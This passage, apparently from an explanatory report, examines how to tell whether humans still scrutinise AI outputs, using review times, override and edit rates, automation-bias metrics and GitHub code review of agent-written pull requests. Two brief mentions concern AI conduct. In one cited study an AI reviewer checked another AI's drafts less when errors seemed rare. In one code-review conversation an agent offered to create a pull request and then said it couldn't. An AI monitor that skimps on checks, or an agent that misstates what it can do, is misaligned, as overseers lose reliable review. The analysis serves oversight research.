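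Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, applied the method to 185,044 reports by 74 radiologists at two Beijing hospitals. The AI searched chest scans for lung nodules, so the same radiologists' reports on scans of other body parts served as the comparison. At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, the time to draft a chest report fell from 9.22 minutes before the AI to 6.63 minutes in the second year after it, while the time for other reports went from 7.36 to 7.39 minutes over the same period. The estimated effect of the AI was a reduction of 2.66 minutes. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, which had only one year of data with the AI, the estimate was an increase of 0.90 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

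The estimate for both hospitals together was an increase of 0.86 minutes, even though one hospital had become much faster and the other hadn't clearly changed. Liu and colleagues advise caution with the combined figure because the hospitals adopted the AI at different times. A change in each hospital's share of the reports is probably a large part of the problem. Anzhen supplied 21% of the chest reports from before the AI and 75% of those from after it, and its chest reports had taken about three minutes longer than the other hospital's from the start. Combining the hospitals can therefore make chest reports appear to take longer after the AI even if no radiologist became slower.

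It is unclear whether the radiologists at Anzhen saved 2.66 minutes by examining the scans less closely. The measured time included typing, because it ran from loading the images to submitting the report. The AI also generated report text, so some of the saving may have come from less typing.

### Staggered rollouts and held-back cases

Organisations usually introduce software in stages, and if they choose the order at random, the people still waiting make a good comparison group. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) used this design to study AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. They gave the drafts to 25 randomly chosen physicians immediately and to another 27 three weeks later. Another 70 physicians, who hadn't volunteered, never received them. They measured reading time from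 when a physician last selected the message to when the physician clicked to start a reply.

In the group that started at once, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. But it also rose in the waiting group, from 25 to 29 seconds, before those physicians had received any drafts. By these medians alone, the AI added only about one second. The full statistical model used 10,679 replies from all three groups and estimated a 21.8% increase in reading time, with an interval from 5.2% to 41.0%. An increase is plausible, since physicians had a draft to read as well as the message, but its size is uncertain. The time spent writing replies didn't change significantly, although the replies became about 18% longer.

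It helps to time reading and writing separately, because the total time can hide a shift from one to the other. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), a study at a Dutch hospital, compared replies that kept a meaningful part of the AI's draft with replies that clinicians wrote from scratch. With the draft, the median time before starting a reply was 53 seconds instead of 34, and the median writing time was 74 seconds instead of 88. The total time did not differ significantly, at 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without. However, the clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the two groups may have differed.

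Reading time doesn't always rise. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the other trials in live use found no change in the time clinicians spent reading or writing.

A staggered rollout also needs enough people both with and without the AI tool. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* covers AI software for writing clinical notes in a network of emergency departments. In the earlier period, only two or three clinicians used it, compared with 248 who didn't. A difference-in-differences analysis of how soon clinicians finished their notes gave an estimate of +5.06 hours, which wasn't statistically significant. With so few early users, this is very weak evidence for or against an effect.

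Once the last team has the AI, the comparison group is gone. The benefits office can keep one by holding back a random share of claims for officers to decide without the AI. If it holds back 100 of its 1,000 claims a month, the same officers will be working under the same rules on what is, on average, the same mix of claims. Suppose review times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. After one month, the margin of error for the difference between the two averages is then about two minutes:

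1.96 × 10 × √(1/100 + 1/900) ≈ 2.1

The office has to choose the held-back claims at random, because officers who could choose them might do as the German radiologists did. Its log also has to record review time the same way for both groups.

Officers who have worked with AI drafts for a year may not review held-back claims, which come without a draft, the way they did before adoption. They may be out of practice at reading a file from scratch, or may take extra care because they know there is no draft. The comparison therefore measures the AI's current effect, which may differ from its effect when the office first adopted it.

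### What happened when patent examiners got less time

These designs can show that the AI shortened reviews, but not that shorter reviews involve less scrutiny. The earlier case of the US Patent Office helps test the second claim, because examiners there get fewer hours per application after each promotion but no new tool.

Before granting a patent, an examiner searches earlier inventions and publications to see whether the invention is new and not obvious. The patent office sets an expected number of hours for this, and each promotion reduces it by roughly 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 has 45.1 hours per application and one at GS-14 has 23.4. In compound tools, one of the simplest fields, they have 19.7 and 10.2 hours. An examiner who can't state a reason for rejection must grant the patent, so running out of time favours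 approval. An officer who approves the AI's draft unless something looks wrong is in a similar position.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotions. Between GS-7 and GS-14, an examiner's grant rate rose by 19 percentage points, or 11 points after separately adjusting for years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%.

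The examiners also seem to have searched less. The share of prior art listed in granted patents that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 percentage points, from an average of about 55%. Obviousness rejections also made up a smaller share of all rejections. These are especially slow to prepare because the examiner may have to combine several earlier documents.

The quality of the granted patents also appears to have fallen. Owners were 21 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years if the examiner was at grade GS-14 rather than GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight years. Renewal is an indirect measure of quality, since an owner may abandon a valid patent that earns no money. Frakes and Wasserman didn't test whether the patents would survive in court.

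Promotion changes more than the hours, so there are other possible explanations. The longer examiners stayed at one grade, the more their grant rate eventually tended to fall, and it jumped again at the next promotion. This is evidence against the explanation that examiners become more generous as they gain experience. Supervision is a more serious concern, because at the last two promotions examiners also gain authority to sign some or all decisions alone. Grant rates had already risen at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision, though supervisors may informally relax their checks.

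Frakes and Wasserman give another reason to doubt that examiners were slacking because nobody was watching. Obviousness rejections fell most, while rejections for lack of usefulness or an unsuitable subject, which need no search of the prior art, didn't fall at all. This pattern fits a shortage of time better than a general loss of effort.

The result doesn't necessarily apply to offices that adopt AI, because the patent examiners had fewer hours for the same work. An AI that does part of the work can shorten a review without reducing the time spent on checking. But if managers raise the quota by more than the AI saves, their officers will be in much the same position as the promoted examiners.

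### When a change in time is evidence of a change in depth

The benefits office therefore needs to estimate how much time the AI could save without affecting the checks. Suppose that, of the original 26 minutes, officers spent 10 finding documents, 8 comparing them and 8 writing down the reasons. An AI that finds the documents and writes the reasons can save at most 18 minutes. Officers who now average 13 minutes could be comparing the documents as carefully as before, with 5 minutes left to read the draft. Officers who average 5 minutes are probably comparing them less carefully, unless the AI's layout also makes the comparison faster.

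A fall in review time is good evidence of shallower review if it is larger than the AI's help can explain. The fall should also appear when the office compares similar claims, measures time the same way before and after adoption, and subtracts the change in a comparison group. Before the AI is introduced, observers can use a stopwatch to time each step of the review.

The office should also count how many claims fell below the minimum time for the check, before and after the AI, because this is more informative than the average. In the German study, scans labelled "normal" had a median reading time of 16 seconds but a mean of 39, because some readings took very long. An average of 13 minutes at the benefits office could include hundreds of claims that took one minute each. In Beijing, Liu and colleagues excluded all reports that took less than half a minute, 3.2% of the total, as probable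 system errors. That is reasonable in a study of efficiency, but an auditor interested in review depth should look at those reports first.

The patent study also suggests looking at which checks disappear. Suppose officers used to phone the employer on one claim in 20 and now do so on one in 100, although the claims are similar and the AI provides nothing to replace the call. The office then has good reason to think that some of the time saved came from less checking.

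A rise in review time is harder to interpret. Physicians who took longer over their messages also had the AI's draft to read, and radiologists may have been slower in the first year because they were learning to use the AI. The benefits office has to find out whether officers spent the extra minutes on the claimant's file or on the AI's draft before it counts them as deeper review.

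## What approval, override and edit rates reveal

Most systems record when an officer disagrees with the AI, because the officer has to change or reject the draft. Review times don't show this. The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. If officers override 3% of drafts, they approve the other 97% unchanged, and a manager may suspect that they are approving drafts without looking at them.

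Overrides come from two sources. Sometimes the AI is wrong and the officer catches it, and sometimes the AI is right and the officer overrides it anyway. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the detection rate, and f the share of correct outputs that officers override. Out of 1,000 drafts, 1,000 × e are wrong, and officers override a share d of them. The other 1,000 × (1 − e) are right, and officers override a share f of those. Adding the two and dividing by 1,000 gives:

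override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The log contains only the left-hand side. Here are three offices with an override rate of 3%.

| Office | e | d | f | Overrides per 1,000 | Wrong drafts approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect review | 3% | 100% | 0% | 30 | 0 |
| Weak review | 20% | 15% | 0% | 30 | 170 |
| No detection | 10% | 0% | 3.3% | 30 | 100 |

In the office with no detection, all 30 overrides replace a correct draft with a wrong decision, so the office would make fewer mistakes if its officers approved every draft.

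The override rate becomes more useful once the office knows e, the AI's error rate, for instance from having experts decide a sample of claims without seeing the AI's answers. Officers can't catch more errors than they override decisions, so d, the share of errors they catch, is at most the override rate divided by e. If the AI errs on 20% of claims and officers override 3%, they catch at most 15% of its errors. If the AI errs on 2% and officers override 3%, they could be catching all of its errors.

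### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Suppose officers never override a correct draft, and their override rate falls from 6% to 3% over a year. If they catch every error, the AI's error rate has halved. But if the AI still errs on 10% of claims, officers have gone from catching 60% of its errors to 30%, and now approve 70 wrong drafts per 1,000 instead of 40.

Both changes can happen together, since there is less reason to check an AI that is seldom wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI that reviewed another AI's drafts. The reviewer was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 27/600 = 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The reviewer checked more when it had been given a higher error rate, though not in the way the paper's model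 predicted. Human reviewers may behave differently, but if they respond like this, e might fall from 10% to 6% while d falls from 60% to 50%. The override rate would again drop from 6% to 3%, and officers would approve 30 wrong drafts per 1,000 instead of 40, even though they were reviewing less deeply.

Officers may also become more reluctant to object without getting worse at spotting errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection theory to people receiving AI advice. The theory separates reluctance to object from the ability to spot errors by comparing how often people accept correct advice with how often they accept incorrect advice. In the notation used here, the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones is z(d) − z(f), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve.

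In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the AI's correct ratings. If the AI erred 10% of the time, these rates would give an override rate of 0.1 × 0.44 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 13.4%, and about two-thirds of the overrides would reject correct outputs. If the same experts became more reluctant to override and rejected only 2% of correct outputs, the formula implies that they would catch about 18% of errors. Their override rate would fall to 3.6% with no loss of ability.

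Reviewers sometimes disagree with the AI without overriding it. The experts in *EduPanel* rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the AI's rating was wrong.

### Very low and very high override rates

Catalonia's prisons use a statistical tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. About 100 staff validators decide whether the tool's risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official says the validators agree with the tool in at least 95% of cases, an override rate of 5% or less.

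An official report from 2014 gave the tool a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%. On the usual definitions, it rated 23% of those who reoffended as low risk and 43% of those who didn't as medium or high risk. To judge review fairly, e should include only errors that a reviewer could have found at the time. A reasonable prediction can turn out wrong, and nobody can tell from a file that a particular medium-risk inmate will stay out of trouble. If e included every wrong prediction, it would be at least 23%, and validators with a 5% override rate would catch at most about a fifth of the errors. The rate of errors that reviewers could have found is unknown here, and AlgorithmWatch reports that nobody outside the administration had audited the tool in eleven years.

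Kentucky judges showed the opposite pattern. A 2011 law recommended that they release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without requiring money bail. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, the median judge followed this recommendation for only 37% of these defendants, overriding it about two-thirds of the time. The share of these defendants released before trial rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

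Stevenson's own study of the reform found that judges' bail decisions changed when the law took effect, then drifted back towards their old habits. As they drifted back, judges overrode the tool's recommendations more often. An analyst who saw only the override rate might conclude that judges were scrutinising the tool more closely each year.

Overrides don't necessarily improve decisions either. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined US federal officers who supervise people after a conviction and may override a tool's risk classification. The officers' overrides did not improve prediction.

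### Patterns that say more than the total

An officer who checks the file should override more often where the AI makes more mistakes. Suppose the AI errs on 2% of the drafts it marks as high-confidence and 20% of those it marks as low-confidence. Officers who catch half the errors and leave correct drafts alone would override 1% of the first group and 10% of the second. If they override 3% of each group, their overrides probably have little to do with the AI's errors.

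The office has to confirm that the low-confidence drafts contain more errors, because if they don't, careful review would also produce a flat rate. The office can also compare simple and difficult claims, but errors in difficult claims may be harder to see. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. If officers can see the AI's confidence level, they may reject low-confidence drafts without opening the file, which would look like attentive review.

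A jump in the approval rate at a score threshold shows that the AI's label itself affects decisions. Suppose the AI scores claims from 0 to 100 and labels those scoring 70 or more "approve". Claims that score 69 and 70 are almost identical, so if officers approve far more of the claims that score 70, the label is the likely cause.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research by the economist Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky. Defendants with up to 13 points counted as low or moderate risk, and those with 14 or more as high risk. Judges saw the category but not the points. After a 2011 law recommended no money bail for the low and moderate categories, judges made that decision 50% more often for defendants just below the cut-off, and as often as before for those just above it. The risk assessment had not changed, so judges were responding to the recommendation.

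In Albright's interpretation, the recommendation shifted some of the blame for a bad outcome from the judge to the legislature. A judge could examine a case as closely as before, reach the same view of the risk, and still decide differently, so the change in decisions doesn't show that judges stopped reading the files.

Differences between reviewers are also informative, especially if they shrink. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Suppose the benefits office's ten officers used to refuse between 8% and 22% of claims, and with the AI they all refuse between 13% and 15%. They may be copying the AI, or the AI may have reminded them of a rule that some had been applying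 wrongly. Claims that the office holds back from the AI can help distinguish these explanations. If officers still differ widely on those claims, the AI's drafts are making their other decisions more alike, though this doesn't settle whether the drafts are right.

The most direct of these tests is whether decisions still respond to facts the AI didn't have. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could study this because of a software fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has condensed the county's records on each family into a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

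De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The workers didn't know the correct score, but they had the information from the call and access to the records, and they probably couldn't have done this from the score alone. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, however, so the result is weaker evidence of how workers would handle a large error.

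A benefits office could pick out claims where an employer's letter contradicted the income on the form but arrived after the AI had written its draft. If officers override the AI no more often on these claims than on others, they may not be reading the letters. They may also be reading them and finding the difference too small to affect the claimant's entitlement, so the office should look at a few of the letters before drawing a conclusion.

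### What changed when auditors saw the AI's answers

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an overall rate can hide. Headway, a network of 80,000 mental health providers, employs licensed therapists to audit the notes providers write after a patient's first session. An auditor passes or fails each note on 13 items, such as whether it records the patient's trauma history. From April to July 2025, ten auditors reviewed 9,711 notes without AI. In August and September, they reviewed another 2,677 notes with a pass or fail recommendation and a short explanation for each item from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

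Average review time fell by 8%, to 8.06 minutes per note, and the average pass rate rose by about 2%. A manager watching these two figures would have seen a slightly faster process with nearly the same results.

Changes in pass rates varied far more across individual auditors and items, from a fall of 35% to a rise of 35%. No single auditor accounted for the spread. Pass rates hardly changed on items where auditors agreed with the AI less than 90% of the time. The large rises and falls were on items where they agreed with it at least 90% of the time. Pass rates rose for history of trauma, self-harm and harm to others, and fell substantially for having an evidence-based treatment plan.

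High agreement alone doesn't show that the AI influenced the auditors, because they might have given the same answers without it. High agreement combined with a large shift in the pass rate is stronger evidence. Suppose the pass rate on an item rises from 60% to 80% after the AI is introduced, and auditors agree with the AI on 98% of notes. The AI must then be passing between 78% and 82% of them. If the earlier notes were similar, auditors working alone would have disagreed with the AI on at least 18% of them. So either the notes are different now, or the auditors are judging them differently.

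The study can't show which, because it only compares one period with the next. The later notes may have been better or come from different patients, and Headway may have changed its instructions to auditors. The auditors also knew the AI was new, which may have made them unusually attentive to it. Many ratings came from the same few auditors, which the analysis didn't fully account for.

It is also unclear whether the auditors became more accurate. Trauma history can be scattered across a note, so the AI may have found passages that auditors used to miss. The auditors may also have deferred to the AI. McLeod and colleagues had no independent panel to decide which ratings were correct, and they point out that Headway also uses auditors' ratings as its benchmark for the AI. If auditors copy the AI, it will seem to become more accurate. Headway could run the AI on the older notes to see how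 often auditors agreed with it before they could see its answers.

### What edits to AI drafts show

When an AI writes text, reviewers can change part of it instead of accepting or rejecting the whole, and software can measure how much they changed. One common measure is edit distance, the number of words a person would have to add, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. If the AI writes "The claimant earns £900 a month and qualifies" and the officer changes it to "The claimant earns £1,900 a month and does not qualify", the officer has replaced two words and added two. These four edits reverse the decision. They equal 40% of the ten words in the final sentence, but would equal only 1% of a 400-word letter.

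Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report the share of each note that physicians kept when software listened to a medical appointment and drafted the note. The vendor calculated this share as 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the final note). If a physician deletes 100 words from a 200-word draft and changes nothing else, the result is 1 − (100 ÷ 100), or 0% kept, even though the AI wrote every word of the final note.

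In the 960 notes with data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. An untouched note may have been correct. The physicians assessed 356 drafts for errors and had no concerns about 68% of them, but in 5.3% they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Taylor and colleagues propose watching for changes in the share of unedited notes as an early sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant. A rise could be a useful warning, but better drafts would also raise the share.

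Other measures count shared words. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, whose Dutch hospital study timed replies to patients, used two, ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1. They read ROUGE-1 as the share of the draft's words that also appear in the message the clinician sent. BLEU-1 is similar but measures precision, the share of one text's words that match the other. When clinicians kept a meaningful part of the draft, the median ROUGE-1 score was 86%. Replies written from scratch still scored 16%, since any two messages on the same subject share some words. Neither measure depends on word order, so "approve, do not refuse" and "refuse, do not approve" count as a perfect match.

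The Dutch study also gives a reason not to equate unchanged text with careless reading. Clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft took about as long to start their reply as those who discarded nearly all of it (medians of 53 and 54 seconds). That time includes reading the patient's message, so it doesn't show how closely anybody read the draft.

The content of the edits is more informative than their number. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts and final versions from 200 appointments at a Californian medical centre. An algorithm marked 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which the researchers grouped into 713 edited passages and sorted by subject. A passage could fall under several subjects:

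| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and other orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language style | 7.2% |

In one example, an edit changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", correcting the dose of an epilepsy drug taken twice a day. Edits like this are good evidence that somebody compared the draft with what they knew about the patient. An office could count them separately from changes of wording, although the eight people who sorted the edits agreed only moderately on the categories.

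Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so their results don't show how many errors remained in unedited notes. The clinicians had also seen the patient and could correct a draft from memory. An officer who has never met the claimant has to open the file to find the same kind of mistake.

### Measuring whether the AI changed anyone's mind

An approval can mean that the AI persuaded the officer, or that the officer would have made the same decision anyway. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, proposes metrics to separate these cases using the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the person's final decision. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The table applies them to 100 imaginary claims.

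| First judgement | AI | Final decision | Claims | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | Shared error |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | Officer corrected both |
| wrong | right | wrong | 6 | Officer ignored good advice |
| wrong | right | right | 9 | AI corrected the officer |
| right | wrong | wrong | 6 | AI misled the officer |
| right | wrong | right | 6 | Officer resisted bad advice |
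| right | right | wrong | 0 | Officer abandoned a shared right answer |
| right | right | right | 70 | Shared right answer |

The final decisions match the AI on 88 claims, but officers had already agreed with it on 73 of them. Officers switched to the AI's decision on only 15 claims, nine times for the better and six for the worse. The override rate is 12%. In the identity, e is 15%, d is 40% (6 out of 15), and f is about 7% (6 out of 85).

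Campagner and colleagues measure automation bias by comparing how often the AI misled people (a) with how often they resisted its bad advice (b). With N cases in total, the metric is an odds ratio:

automation bias = [a ÷ (N − a)] × [(N − b) ÷ b]

Here both a and b are 6, so the result is 1. A much higher value would mean that people usually followed bad advice. A matching metric for "self-anchoring" compares good advice that people ignored with good advice that they accepted, and is about 0.65 here. The "influence index" measures how much agreement with the AI rises between the first judgement and the final decision, adjusted for chance agreement.

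In four medical studies with over 15,000 decisions, these metrics showed differences that agreement rates did not. Radiologists reading knee scans ended up agreeing with the AI 71% of the time, and orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays 72% of the time. But the influence index was about zero for the radiologists and 0.27 for the orthopaedists. The radiologists changed their decisions on 6% of cases and the orthopaedists on 24%. The radiologists had a self-anchoring score of 6.94, which means they mostly kept their own wrong answers when the AI had the right one. The X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

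When the person and the AI are both right, the "appropriate reliance" metric counts a success only if the person became more confident after seeing the AI's advice. A radiologist who was right and already completely sure therefore lowers the score. This may partly explain why "appropriate influence", which compares appropriate reliance with what chance would produce, was negative in three of the four studies.

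The bigger obstacle for the benefits office is its lack of first judgements, because its officers see the AI's draft from the start. It could ask them to decide a sample of claims before seeing the draft, as participants in the four studies did, but having to commit to an answer may make them read the file more carefully than usual.

*Beyond AI advice* describes how to get around this in data without first judgements by comparing people who saw the AI's advice with a control group who didn't. The claims that the office holds back at random could serve as the control group if the AI also drafts decisions on them that officers don't see. Suppose officers disagree with the hidden draft on 27% of these claims but override only 12% of the drafts they can see. Seeing the drafts has then removed (27 − 12) ÷ 27, or about 56%, of the disagreement that would otherwise have occurred. This corresponds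 to the 15 claims in the table on which officers switched to the AI's answer. The office would know that officers had switched on about 15 claims, but it would need to know the correct decisions to learn that they were right to switch on nine and wrong on six.

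## Code review as a test case

Programmers who work on the same software rarely change the shared version directly. They edit a copy and then open a pull request, which is a proposal to add their changes to the shared version. During the review, colleagues can read the changed lines, comment on them and ask for corrections. A satisfied reviewer can record an approval. Somebody with the necessary rights then merges the pull request, adding the changes to the shared version. If the author revises the proposal before the merge, the review starts again, as *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) explains. In the benefits office, the pull request would be the drafted decision, the approval would be the officer's signature, and the merge would be sending the letter.

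Public projects on GitHub, a website that hosts software, offer an unusually open record of this process. Anyone can see who opened a pull request, the successive versions of the code, the comments and the lines they refer to, and when each of these appeared. The record goes back to years before coding agents, which are AI systems that can write a whole change from an instruction and open the pull request themselves. Agents such as GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Devin usually leave recognisable account or branch names, so researchers can compare agent-written changes with human-written ones in the same project. (A programmer who submits AI-written code under their own name may still count as human.)

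### Changes with no recorded review

The simplest measure is the share of pull requests that nobody reviewed. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub repositories (those with at least 100 stars).

| Who reviewed | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 20,621 | 61.4% |
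| Only AI agents | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| Only people | 1,316 | 3.9% |

Agents alone reviewed 58.8% of the 12,975 pull requests that had any review. People visibly took part in reviewing 5,350, or 15.9% of all pull requests, reviewed or not. The paper's text says that agents and people both reviewed 40.34% of the reviewed pull requests, but its counts give 31.1%.

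"No recorded review" here means nobody left a comment. Duma and colleagues point out that maintainers may have read the code and approved it without commenting. The count also isn't limited to merged changes, so some of this code may never have entered the software.

The 61% figure depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 28.9% of the agent-written ones had no recorded review, against 34.5% of the human-written ones. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The counts imply that in the remaining repositories, 74% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. The 61% figure is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are more lenient with agents than with people.

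In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked only merged changes, month by month, in 2,860 repositories. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady 14% for human-written changes. Their data went back to 2020, but they found no trends of interest before agents arrived. Review wasn't necessarily deep in those years, however. Duma and colleagues cite earlier research that found short discussions, few reviewers and quick approvals.

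Among projects that merged some changes without review, the share that went unreviewed varied with the type of change. Nobody reviewed 69% of agent-written tests, 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects skip review where they see little risk. That may be sensible, though a badly written test can let a mistake elsewhere go unnoticed.

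### Does the agent's user count as a reviewer?

A developer has usually told the agent what to do in an agent-written pull request. Agarwal and colleagues treated that developer as the author and recorded who else took part. These figures are averages across projects for the whole period, which is why the share without human review is higher than the 12% for February 2026.

| People in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
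|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer counts as the author of agent-written changes, somebody else reviewed 25.4% of them, compared with 48.0% of human-written changes. But if the agent counts as the author, the developer's review also counts as independent, and independent review covers 65.5% of agent-written changes, a higher share than for human-written ones.

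Both readings are defensible. A developer who reads the agent's code line by line is checking code they didn't write, which can be deep review. But if the developer misunderstood the problem and gave the agent the wrong instruction, a colleague is more likely than the developer to notice the mistake.

### Time to merge

Time to merge is the time between when a pull request is opened and when it is merged. It includes nights, queues and automated tests, so it is only a loose upper limit on how long anyone spent reading during that period. It leaves out any reading done before the pull request was opened.

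Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge agent-written changes rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026. For human-written changes, it rose from about five hours to eight. Agent-written changes still merged sooner, but the gap shrank from more than tenfold to roughly threefold.

In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent-written pull requests merged within a minute. A reviewer who first saw the code in the pull request can't have read much of it in that time. These pull requests tended to be smaller than the others (a median of 68 changed lines against 104) and touched critical configuration files less often (7.1% against 18.4%).

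The rate also differed between agents, from 42.9% for Codex to 0.1% for Copilot. Codex opened about two-thirds of all the pull requests, so by these figures it accounts for about 98% of the immediate merges. A gap this large probably has more to do with how people use the two tools than with how carefully they review. A developer who reads the finished code inside the tool, and only then opens a pull request, can reasonably merge it at once. That isn't possible when the agent opens the pull request before it starts writing code. Duma and colleagues used the same dataset, so Codex probably has a large effect on their 61% figure as well.

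### Comments and review rounds

A comment is better evidence of review than a timestamp, because its content can show that somebody understood the code. The number of comments is harder to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with 2,275 merged human-written ones from the same Python projects and periods. Pull requests from all five agents merged faster on average than the human-written ones, although the difference was small, and clear only for Copilot and Codex. Yet pull requests from four of the agents also drew more comments on average than human-written ones, clearly so for Copilot, Cursor and Devin, while those from Codex drew fewer.

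Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' code overall, with no review comments on 50.2% of agent-written changes, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones. The two studies cover different repositories and mixtures of agents, but the results could differ even within one project. For example, half of the agent-written changes might get no comments and the other half six each, while 40% of the human-written changes get none and the rest get four each. Agents' changes would then be more likely to have no comments, but would average 3.0 comments against 2.4. They could also have a shorter median time to merge if the uncommented changes merge within minutes.

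In the popular repositories, agents wrote 28,004 of the 39,122 review comments on agent-written pull requests, and even the human comments may not assess the code. Where Duma and colleagues could compare agent-written and human-written pull requests, 25.9% of human comments on the agent-written ones were instructions to an agent, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", compared with 1.6% on the human-written ones. Most other human comments went into a category called "human review", which includes detailed criticism but also "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

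Review rounds are meant to capture how much back-and-forth a change needed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 projects. Conversations had 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed other people's code. But only 6,519 of the conversations were people reviewing agents' code, and the paper counts each comment as a round, including the agent's own replies. The average for human-written code was 1.76 comments, so the increase is about a fifth of a comment per conversation.

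Agents often reply to review comments, whereas a human author can fix a problem without answering. In one conversation of 16 turns, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then said it couldn't. Much of the reviewer's extra effort went into managing the agent rather than examining the code.

Zhong and colleagues also classified the opening comments. Questions aimed at understanding the code made up 31% of people's comments on human-written code and 17% of their comments on agents' code. A reviewer who asks why a line was removed has read it and thought about its purpose, so a smaller share of such questions could mean shallower review. It could also mean that reviewers don't expect a useful answer from an agent, or that the agents' changes were simpler.

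### Commits after approval

A commit is a saved set of edits. If the author adds commits after the approval, the merged code differs from what the reviewer approved. A project could count these cases and check whether anyone looked at the late commits. Some are harmless, such as when a reviewer approves a change on the understanding that the author will correct a spelling mistake before merging. The absence of late commits isn't evidence of careful review, since a reviewer can approve the final version without reading it. Some projects automatically cancel an approval when new code arrives, so the approval always comes last in their records.

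Zhong and colleagues measured a related outcome, whether a review comment led to a change in the code. After the reviewer's opening remarks, 47.6% of conversations about human-written code went straight to a related change that the project kept, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. About two-thirds of those conversations continued with a reply from the agent, and a correction could follow later, so the other comments weren't necessarily ignored. The measure also leaves out corrections in pull requests that the project eventually rejected, even if a reviewer had found a serious fault.

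### Do reviewers become less careful with experience?

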